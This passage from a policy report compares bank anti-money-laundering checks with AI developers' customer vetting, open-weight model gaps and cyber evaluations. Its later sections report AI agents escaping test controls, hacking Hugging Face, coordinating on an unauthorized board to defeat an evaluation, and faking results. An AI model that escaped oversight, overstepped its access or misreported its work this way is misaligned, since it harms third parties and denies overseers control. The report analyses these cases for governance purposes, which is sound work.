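| Did the vetting work? | Results of random re-checks and fake applications, including bad results, and what the developer changed | Bank of America, which repeated an unwelcome test |
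| Had the program outgrown its staff? | Applications per reviewer, backlogs, and the date of the last review | Monzo and Starling |
| What happened after approval? | Alerts about the customer, who dismissed them, and why | Barclays, after the police warning |

The reviewer's reason for an approval needs to be specific. "Meets the criteria" would be of little use, since a reviewer could write it about anybody. She might instead write that she called two clients on numbers she found independently, that one tester's certificate had expired, and that she therefore approved ten users instead of 75. Recording the expired certificate shows that she saw a weakness and responded to it. She should also write down what would change her mind, such as a new owner or a sudden rise in requests, so that the approval is reconsidered if the facts behind it change.

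The developer should also keep records of its decisions on similar applicants, including those it refused. If it had approved 40 comparable firms on the same evidence and 39 caused no trouble, its approval of the other one looks much more reasonable than it would if judged alone. An investigator could also mix these files and run the blind review described above.

The developer has to keep these records longer than it keeps the customer's requests. The hospital might not discover the break-in for several months, after a 30-day retention period like Anthropic's has ended. Even without the requests, the developer should be able to show which alerts the account set off and what the developer's staff did about them. The five-year rule for banks' due diligence files would be a sensible starting point.

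Good records can also be used against the company that keeps them. The FCA built much of its case from Monzo's own reports, and FinCEN used Bank of America's own tests. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise staff to write less down, but a developer that intends to act on what it learns needs records to prove that it was careful. Writing less down would make sense only for a company that expected to ignore the warnings. Regulators could encourage firms to keep records by reducing penalties for those that find a fault themselves, report it and fix it promptly.

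## Does risk-based due diligence reduce crime, and at what cost?

A supervisor can find a bank's controls reasonable without knowing whether they prevented any crime. Governments have followed FATF's rules for more than thirty years, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much crime the rules prevent. We have fair evidence that the rules lead criminals to move their money elsewhere and that they help investigators. Whether the rules justify their cost depends mostly on how many criminals they deter, which is very hard to measure.

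### How much criminal money do authorities take?

Critics of the system usually divide the money that authorities take from criminals by the money that criminals make. The table gives three versions of this calculation. One is from *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), and another is from *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) by Europol, the EU's police agency. The third is from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), with totals as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021).

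| Estimate | Criminal money in a year | Amount taken in a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNODC, world | $1.6 trillion available for laundering | $3.1 billion seized | 0.2% |
| Europol, EU | €110 billion from illicit markets | €2.4 billion seized or frozen, €1.2 billion confiscated | 2.2% and 1.1% |
| Pol, world | $3 trillion | $3 billion | 0.1% |

UNODC's researchers combined earlier studies and estimated that criminals made about $2.1 trillion in 2009, of which $1.6 trillion could have been laundered through the financial system. They did not measure criminal income directly. They put the laundered amount between $1.2 trillion and $2.3 trillion, and warned that it would be higher if it included tax offences.

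The amount seized is the less reliable of the two figures in the calculation. It comes from only 38 countries, and over 80% of it was seized in North America, which leaves at most $620 million for the reporting countries elsewhere. The true world total was probably higher, but even if it was five times the reported amount, authorities seized only about 1% of the money.

Europol surveyed the offices that recover criminal assets in EU countries. It dropped the highest and lowest figures for each year, averaged the rest, and scaled the result up to the whole EU. The highest figures ranged from €4.4 billion to €9.1 billion and averaged about €6.5 billion. That average is nearly three times Europol's estimate for the entire EU, and about 6% of the €110 billion. Europol may have had good reasons to leave such figures out, since countries value assets differently, but doing so changes the estimate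 a great deal.

Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated and that his findings "cannot be definitive". His $3 billion figure may well be too low, because it is close to UNODC's count, which is incomplete.

All three estimates support the claim that criminals keep nearly all their money, but they are much weaker evidence about the amount of crime. UNODC contrasts its 0.2% estimate for money with the more than 40% of the world's cocaine that authorities seize, and asks whether something is wrong with the controls on money. Yet UNODC also estimates that retail cocaine sales brought in $85 billion in 2009. A trade can thrive even when authorities intercept much of its product, so a higher interception rate for money would not prove that there was less crime.

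Some of the money also never enters a bank. A street dealer who spends his cash on rent and food doesn't need one, so due diligence can't affect him. UNODC estimated that traffickers made $84 billion in gross profits from cocaine, of which about $53 billion was available for laundering.

### Compliance on paper and in practice

FATF's evaluations are the main official test of the system. FATF (2022) summarized the results for 120 countries evaluated since 2013. In 76% of countries the laws and regulations were satisfactory, up from 36% in 2012, but the ratings for effectiveness were far worse:

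- 97% of countries had low or moderate effectiveness at getting banks and other firms to prevent laundering;
- 10% had effective supervision;
- 9% were substantially effective at making company ownership transparent, though 52% had adequate laws on it.

The contrast between the ratings for laws and those for effectiveness is probably somewhat exaggerated. FATF updated the ratings for laws where it had follow-up reports, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations. A country that was evaluated in 2015 and reformed in 2018 could therefore get credit for its new laws but none for enforcing them.

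Still, the pattern has persisted. eucrim's *MONEYVAL*, on the European regional body's 2024 annual report, describes better ratings for laws but continuing weaknesses in prosecution, confiscation and preventive measures. FATF has since begun a new round of evaluations that focuses on effectiveness. It approved the first, on Latvia, in June 2025 (FATF, 2025) and adopted two more that October.

Even a good rating for effectiveness would not show that crime had fallen. Pol objects that FATF has never set a measurable target for reducing crime and that what it calls outcomes are really activities. For example, Judge and Kashyap (2024) note in *Anti-Money Laundering* that FATF praised United States law enforcement partly for the number of money laundering charges it brought. According to research they cite by the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar, prosecutors in the 1990s often added such charges to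 minor drug cases, which led to much longer sentences. More charges can therefore mean harsher treatment of small dealers instead of more success against launderers.

### What happened when the rules changed

Researchers need to compare places or periods with different rules to find out whether the rules reduce crime. Chong and López-de-Silanes compared more than 80 countries in *Money Laundering and Its Regulation* (2015) and found less laundering where the laws were tougher. But they had to estimate laundering from indirect signs, and a country with honest officials may have both tougher laws and less crime without one causing the other.

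A sudden change within one country is better evidence. In 2008 Colombia made its banks adopt stricter controls. In a working paper, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams compared areas with a lot of drug trafficking to areas with little. Bank deposits fell in the trafficking areas after the change, which suggests that the controls kept some drug money out of banks. But banks that had relied on those deposits lent less elsewhere, and small firms that depended on those banks for credit invested and sold less.

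The Colombian study doesn't show that traffickers sold less cocaine. They may have kept their money in cash or moved it some other way. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) found similar displacement among tax evaders in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* When governments made tax havens sign treaties to exchange bank information, evaders mostly did not bring their money home, and some moved it to havens that had no treaty with their country.

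A bank that turns a launderer away may also just be sending him to a business with weaker checks. Judge and Kashyap describe how the US Congress first concentrated on banks, then in 1994 extended the rules to all money services businesses, such as firms that transfer money or change currency. The tax agency supervises these businesses, and reports suggest that it does so much less effectively than bank supervisors do. FinCEN confirmed in 2013 that the rules covered virtual currencies, but compliance seems to have stayed low for years afterwards.

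### What deterrence would look like

Successful deterrence can be invisible in official records, because they include only the crimes that somebody detects. Let $N$ be the number of laundering attempts in a year and $d$ the proportion that authorities detect. The records then show

$$N \times d$$

cases. Suppose that there are 10,000 attempts and authorities detect 1% of them, so the records show 100 cases. The government then improves its controls. Detection doubles to 2%, and half the launderers give up. The records still show $5{,}000 \times 0.02 = 100$ cases, so it looks as though the reform achieved nothing.

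Judge and Kashyap make the same point about seizures. A small total could mean that the system misses nearly everything or that it deters most criminals.

To tell these apart, researchers need evidence that does not depend on what banks detect. If the controls work, professional launderers should charge more because their work is riskier, and surveys of victims should show less of the crimes that depend on laundering, such as large frauds. An amnesty can also reveal some of what the controls missed. When the US tax agency offered reduced penalties from 2009, more than 100,000 taxpayers used the offer and related programs to disclose secret offshore accounts, and paid over $11 billion. That money came from tax evasion, but it shows how much people had hidden.

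### What the system costs

Judge and Kashyap report the usual figure for compliance spending, a LexisNexis estimate that financial firms worldwide spent $274 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022, up from $214 billion in 2020. LexisNexis sells compliance services, so it has a reason to make the burden look large. Banks also find it hard to separate financial crime compliance from their other compliance work.

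GAO's 2020 audit of the American system is narrower but has no such conflict of interest. GAO examined eleven banks and estimated that the direct cost of compliance was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and below 1% at each of the three largest. The banks were not a representative sample, so these figures can't be used to estimate a national total.

According to Pol, compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover from criminals. That sounds damning, but recovered money is not the main benefit the rules are supposed to bring. A better question is how much crime they would have to prevent to be worth their cost. UNODC cites research that puts the social cost of drug abuse at about twice the income from drug trafficking. If the same ratio held for all crime, the rules would have to prevent

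$$\frac{\$274 \text{ billion}}{2} = \$137 \text{ billion}$$

of criminal income a year. That is about 6.5% of UNODC's $2.1 trillion.

This calculation is very rough because it applies a ratio for drugs to every kind of crime and compares spending in 2022 with crime in 2009. It still shows why the argument is so hard to settle. A 6.5% fall in crime would justify the spending, but UNODC's range for criminal income, $1.4 trillion to $3.2 trillion, is too wide for anyone to detect a change that small.

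Counting only what banks spend also leaves out the losses of lawful people whom banks refuse as customers or whose accounts they close. FATF revised its standards in 2025 partly to reduce these losses, but without an estimate of how many people were affected before the revision, it will be hard to tell whether the change works.

### Evidence for investigators, higher costs for criminals

Defenders of the system reply that due diligence is valuable for the evidence it gives investigators as well as for seizures. Judge and Kashyap report that in a US Government Accountability Office survey of staff at six American law enforcement agencies, 72% had used banks' reports in existing investigations between 2015 and 2018. At every agency, most respondents had also used the reports to start or assist new investigations.

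According to FinCEN's figures, most of the US tax agency's criminal cases involve someone who appears in a report. In 2023 the agency's investigators attributed $7.7 billion in seizures to convictions in such cases over the previous three years. That is about $2.6 billion a year from one agency, nearly as much as UNODC had counted in 38 countries. The old interception rates may well be out of date.

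These numbers don't show how many of the cases would have failed without the reports. To find out, the agency would have to compare similar cases with and without them. Many honest restaurant and shop owners also appear in the reports because they deposit a lot of cash. The investigators counted only $225 million in forfeitures, or about 3% of the amount seized, though more may have followed later.

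Defenders can also point to sanctions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments used the same staff, software and reports to find the property of sanctioned Russians. By March 2023, a group including the United States and the EU had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion. That is a benefit, and the sum is far larger than UNODC's total for laundering, but freezing a sanctioned person's property is not the same as taking the proceeds of a crime.

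Potentially the strongest argument for due diligence is that it raises criminals' costs. If the rules raise the cost of laundering by one percentage point, criminals who launder $1.6 trillion a year pay an extra $16 billion, about five times what UNODC found authorities had seized. Most of that money would go to professional launderers, who are criminals too, but robbery, fraud and drug dealing would all become a little less profitable. But nobody has good data on how launderers' fees have changed over time, and Findley and colleagues' experiments suggest that at least one laundering tool, the anonymous company, has stayed cheap and easy to buy.

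Judge and Kashyap have no doubt that the American system is better than having no rules, though they think it falls far short of what is possible. They have good evidence that it helps investigations, but they rely more on plausible reasoning than on measurement to argue that it reduces crime.

### What an AI developer would have to measure

A developer that reports only how many accounts it has closed will have the same problem as the banks. The number can rise because its checks have improved or because there are more attackers. The developer also needs to estimate how much harm its checks prevent, how many lawful users they turn away, and what each review costs.

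Harm prevented is the hardest to estimate because it requires comparing customers who are subject to a check with similar customers who aren't. The developer could introduce a new check for a randomly chosen half of its existing customers a few months before the other half. Staff who don't know which group a customer is in would judge any suspected misuse. The developer should keep its other safeguards on for everyone.

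Even a good trial may be too small to show whether a check works. Suppose each half has 1,000 customers, and ten misuse the model in the unchecked half and five in the checked half. If the check did nothing, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 30% of the time. Developers could get a clearer answer by pooling their results. They could also track what criminals pay for verified accounts, since a rising price would suggest that accounts had become harder to get. And they should find out whether attackers move to another company's model, in which case the check protects that developer but not the public.

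It is easier to count the lawful users who are refused. Suppose a developer refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants. A separate team re-examines 50 of the refusals, chosen at random, and finds that 45 of the applicants were honest and qualified. The developer can estimate that it wrongly refused about 180 people, probably between 160 and 190, and correctly refused about 20. It should also ask a sample of people who abandoned their applications why, because a slow or intrusive process can lead people to give up before the developer makes a decision.

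The cost per review should include the applicant's time as well as the developer's. If that comes to $500 for each of the 1,000 applications, the program costs $500,000, or $25,000 for each bad applicant stopped. It also turns away nine honest applicants for every bad one. (All these figures are invented.) Whether the program is worthwhile would depend mainly on how much damage a bad applicant could do with the model.

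The developer has to start measuring before it tightens its checks. The modern anti-money-laundering system began in 1990 without the targets Pol asks for, and it is too late now to find out how much laundering there was before then.

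## Where does the comparison with AI access break down?

A bank that misses a launderer's first payment usually gets another chance to catch him, because he has to make more payments. An AI developer may get only one chance to stop a harmful user. Developers also lack most of the institutions that support a bank's checks, they compete with models that anyone can download, and their systems can do harm even when the customer means no harm. Some of these differences matter less than they seem to, and a few make the developer's job easier than the bank's.

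### One answer or many transfers

The drug dealer with a million dollars in cash has to move it several times before he can spend it, and each step leaves a record with a bank or another firm. If every step has a 10% chance of arousing suspicion, and the chances are independent, then twenty steps expose him with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Someone who wants to know how to make a virus more contagious might need only one good answer. Monitoring that detects 10% of single events would have a 10% chance of exposing him, and he could copy the answer, pass it on and never use the model again. Monitoring that is poor at judging single events can still work for banks, but it would do little against him.

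Few harms require only one answer from an AI, though. Feldman and colleagues note that most designs from biological AI tools have no practical effect until somebody tests them in a laboratory, which normally requires an institution or a formal collaboration. Anyone who tests a design has to order DNA and equipment, which gives other firms a chance to notice them.

A cyberattack also takes many steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attacker who used a hosted model would leave a long trail of requests, as the hackers in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case did. The comparison with laundering is therefore better for cybersecurity than for biology. It is still imperfect, because an attacker can split the steps among different companies' models,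 and no equivalent of a financial intelligence unit combines the companies' evidence.

### What nobody can take back

A bank can freeze a suspect's money and a court can return it to the victim, but an AI provider that closes a user's account can't take back the answers the model has already given.

Authorities recover little criminal money, so bank checks have to work mainly by keeping criminals out or deterring them. An AI developer can aim to do the same.

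Some dangerous knowledge also expires. An exploit stops working on a computer once the owner installs a fix for the flaw. But publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is before users have installed it. The *Open-weight models* page of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 report on this problem. The researchers gave GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

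A recipe for a pathogen cannot be patched the way a software flaw can. A vaccine may eventually make it less useful, but that can take years, and the recipe stays accurate. Entry checks should therefore be stricter for help that stays dangerous than for help with flaws that defenders can soon repair, even if the two look equally alarming when requested.

### Too few cases to learn from

Banks have many, if imperfect, records of launderers. An AI developer worried that a customer might cause a catastrophe has few or no cases to study.

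A clean record says less than one might hope. If a fraction $p$ of approved customers would cause a catastrophe, the chance that none of $n$ customers does is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

as the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. After 1,500 customers and no catastrophe, the true rate could be as high as one in 500. For a bank that expects some losses from fraud, that might be acceptable. For a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, it would be far too high.

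A developer can learn from smaller events instead. Ansari compares AI monitoring with drug safety and aviation as well as finance. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects, most of them minor, to find the few severe ones. In aviation, investigators are separate from both the airlines and the regulators, and people can report a mistake without the report itself counting as a finding of blame. AI developers could similarly study stolen accounts, false applications and blocked requests.

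Using small cases of misuse to assess the risk of large ones works only if the two are alike. Someone who steals an account to write spam may get in the same way a spy would, so the spam case reveals a weakness that matters for both. But a state-backed group planning one serious attack may have no record of minor misuse, and it would appear safe under a risk score based on spammers.

### Who decides, and by what process?

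A bank needs a licence and can lose it. Supervisors examine its customer checks, governments publish lists of people it may not serve, and the law protects it when it reports a customer in good faith. AI developers, by contrast, mostly write their own conditions for access and judge for themselves whether they have followed them.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence and security think tank, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers. It objects to the lack of accountability, because it is unclear who should set the tiers, what criteria they should publish, and what recourse a refused user has. Some security researchers don't know what kind of access a developer has given them.

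Governments have begun to intervene, but not in ways that look much like bank supervision. In early June 2026 an American executive order created a voluntary arrangement under which the US government previews certain models before any other outside partner. A classified threshold determines which models are covered. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government cited national security and a disputed security flaw. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer because applying the order selectively would have been difficult. It has since released newer versions of both.

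FATF gives a country a year to improve before naming it, but Anthropic's foreign customers lost access overnight. Better customer checks might have allowed a narrower response, but only if they covered every user. Anthropic's verification identifies one representative of an organization and does not establish the nationality of the other users there.

RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act. Articles 91 and 92 let the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and appoint independent experts to help. These powers are published, whereas the US threshold is classified. But they cover the models, not how developers vet their customers. The table compares the main institutions behind a bank's checks with what AI had by late 2026.

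| What supports a bank's checks | Nearest equivalent in AI | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A licence | No general licence for selling access to a model in the US or the EU | An authority that can withdraw permission |
| A supervisor | The EU's AI Office, for models; voluntary reviews in the US | Regular examination of how developers vet customers |
| A common standard | Each developer's own tiers | Shared, published conditions for access |
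| Lists of barred people | The same government sanctions and export-control lists | A shared list of people who have misused AI |
| Reports of suspicion | Duties to report serious incidents in California and the EU | A general duty to report suspicious users, and legal protection for doing so |

Lawmakers have so far done more about examining models than about examining access decisions. The American reviews also reportedly have a gap, since the White House's voluntary framework for checking cyber risk leaves out models that anyone can download, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

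Developers profit from the access they grant, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Banks have the same conflict of interest, as Bank of America's car-auction client showed, but examiners could later read that bank's file and fine the bank. RUSI also points to commercial pressure from governments, since a developer that gives officials early access may gain an advantage in winning their contracts. Without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate alone. A common standard would not remove the pressure, but a developer could cite it when refusing.

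However, FATF also began without most of these institutions, and governments added the supervisors and intelligence units over many years, so AI could follow the same path. RUSI suggests agreeing on minimum disclosure and a shared vocabulary first, then publishing the criteria for reviews and trusted status, and leaving formal standards until later. It concedes that standards bodies are often slower than governments acting in the name of security. Standards bodies are also slower than developers. FATF took until 2012 to put the risk-based approach at the head of its standards, while OpenAI changed the models available to its Blue customers within four months.

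### Models that need no account

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Users don't have to apply for access, and the developer never sees their requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer gives up the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that users can often train away its refusals. Copies remain even if the developer later changes its mind.

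This limits every access program described so far. Feldman and colleagues state that their scheme works only for hosted tools. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing how people use models and found none adequate against a state that runs its own copy. Account checks fail in that case because there is no account to check.

How much this matters depends on how far behind the open models are. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran their own tests of open Chinese models. CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in 2026.

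| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

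AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed on AISI's tests. Epoch AI's higher figure from October doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organizations use different tests.

These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in capability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, a simulated attack, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models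 did so in 20 tasks on average. Even so, it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to break into.

The delay is useful because defenders can repair things in the meantime. Suppose a new restricted model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders repair half of the remaining ones every $h$ months. When an open model catches up after $L$ months, the number of flaws left is

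$$1{,}000 \times 2^{-L/h}$$

The table gives the result for two invented rates of repair.

| Time to repair half the flaws | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months, such as a browser with automatic updates | 250 | 88 |
| 12 months, such as old hospital equipment | 794 | 667 |

A lead of a few months helps defenders much more if they can act quickly, and it doesn't help those still waiting for approval. Anthropic's two-week target for a Red Team decision would use up about 12% of a four-month lead, so a slow review helps attackers even when the decision is right.

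The same reasoning applies less well to biology. A delay is useful there if governments use it to improve DNA screening or vaccines, but human immune systems can't be updated the way software can. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

Launderers can also avoid banks by using cash, informal transfer networks or cryptocurrency, but these are often slower or riskier, so the banks' checks still hinder them. An attacker who switches to an open AI model gives up some capability, but he may save money and nobody monitors his use. AISI put the cost of one full run on its simulated networks at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

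Access checks may also affect how quickly the open models catch up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* mentions that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distillation. If open models depend heavily on copied answers, stopping the fraudulent accounts and proxy sellers that supply those answers would lengthen the lag for everyone. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months that would add.

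### Harm without a bad customer

Customer due diligence is meant to keep dangerous people away from a dangerous product, so it does not address cases like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's product did serious damage without any customer involved.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the incident. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they got around the controls, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible.

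The independent research group METR found that about 700 agents (copies of the models working on their own) attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board while trying to work out how to get past the evaluation.

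Verifying customers' passports, owners and references could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was running the models itself. The monitoring half of due diligence is more relevant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using a makeshift message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation. Banks face the same problem, since monitoring depends on the judgment of the people who review the alerts. A developer could also apply its access tiers to its own staff. Anyone who wanted to run a model with reduced safeguards would then need a named person in charge, a limit on what the model can reach, and a rule for when to stop.

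CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The models pursued goals that their developer had not intended. FATF has no rule for this deeper cause, because bank accounts do not launder money on their own initiative.

The investigation also shows that, without a supervisor, an AI company can choose which period its reviewers examine, which a bank under examination cannot do. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to review only the events from 7 to 13 July. Many of the key events happened in that week, but the alert of 27 June and the first appearance of the behaviour in May fell outside it.

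METR has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

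Some of these problems could also arise with customers who have done nothing wrong. Suppose an honest testing firm gets Red Team Access and tells an agent to test one hospital's network. The agent finds a connection to a supplier's network and attacks that too. The firm had described its identity, owners, skills and purpose accurately. Banks verify the person who acts for a company as well as the company, but here the developer's own software acts for the customer.

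Limiting the number of approved people does little about this risk, because each of them can start many agents. If 500 approved firms each run 200 agents a day, and one run in 10,000 goes beyond its instructions, the expected number of such runs is

$$500 \times 200 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 10$$

a day, without a single dishonest customer. (The figures are invented.) Restricting what an agent can reach would help more than further questions about the firm. For example, the firm could let it connect only to the addresses in the hospital's contract, and require a person's approval for anything else.

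Approval can also come too late for the victim of an attack. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach. A company under attack can't wait two weeks for a decision on its application, but it can get an open model immediately. Critics of open release reply, according to the article, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot.

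### Where a developer has the easier job

Developers can see more of what their customers are doing than most banks can. A bank sees that a testing firm received $30,000 from a hospital, and has to ask what the payment was for. A developer that keeps a tester's requests can see which system he is attacking and what he wants to do to it, and can compare this with the purpose in his application.

The law may limit how far developers can monitor requests. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether existing privacy laws allow as much monitoring as enforcement would need.

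A developer can also adjust its safeguards for each request, whereas a bank usually gives a customer a rating and applies it for months. Suppose an approved tester sends 5,000 requests a month, and 100 of them involve working exploits. The developer could ask for proof of the client's permission before answering those 100, and handle the other 4,900 as it would for anybody. An honest tester would lose little time, and someone who stole the account would gain little without the proof. This depends on recognizing the dangerous requests, which is hard when an attacker splits the work into innocent-looking pieces. But when somebody finds a way around a safeguard, the developer can fix the safeguard for every customer of a hosted model at once.

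Finally, a developer can withdraw access immediately. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that it can do this to all its customers at once, and it held none of their money to return. The same power makes hosted models less dependable. According to AISI, one benefit of open models is that no provider can change or withdraw them. A hospital that has built its defences around a hosted model could lose those defences within hours.

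Withdrawing access quickly makes a wrong approval much less harmful when the customer needs the model for days or weeks, as in most cyberattacks. It doesn't help when he has already copied the one answer he wanted. It also requires someone to act, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff chose not to. The human review that Feldman and colleagues want before any suspension protects innocent researchers from a faulty alarm, but it takes time. For the most dangerous work, a developer could instead pause an account automatically for a few hours while a person reviews the alert. The pause would deny an attacker the time he needed to finish, though it would also delay an innocent tester by an afternoon.
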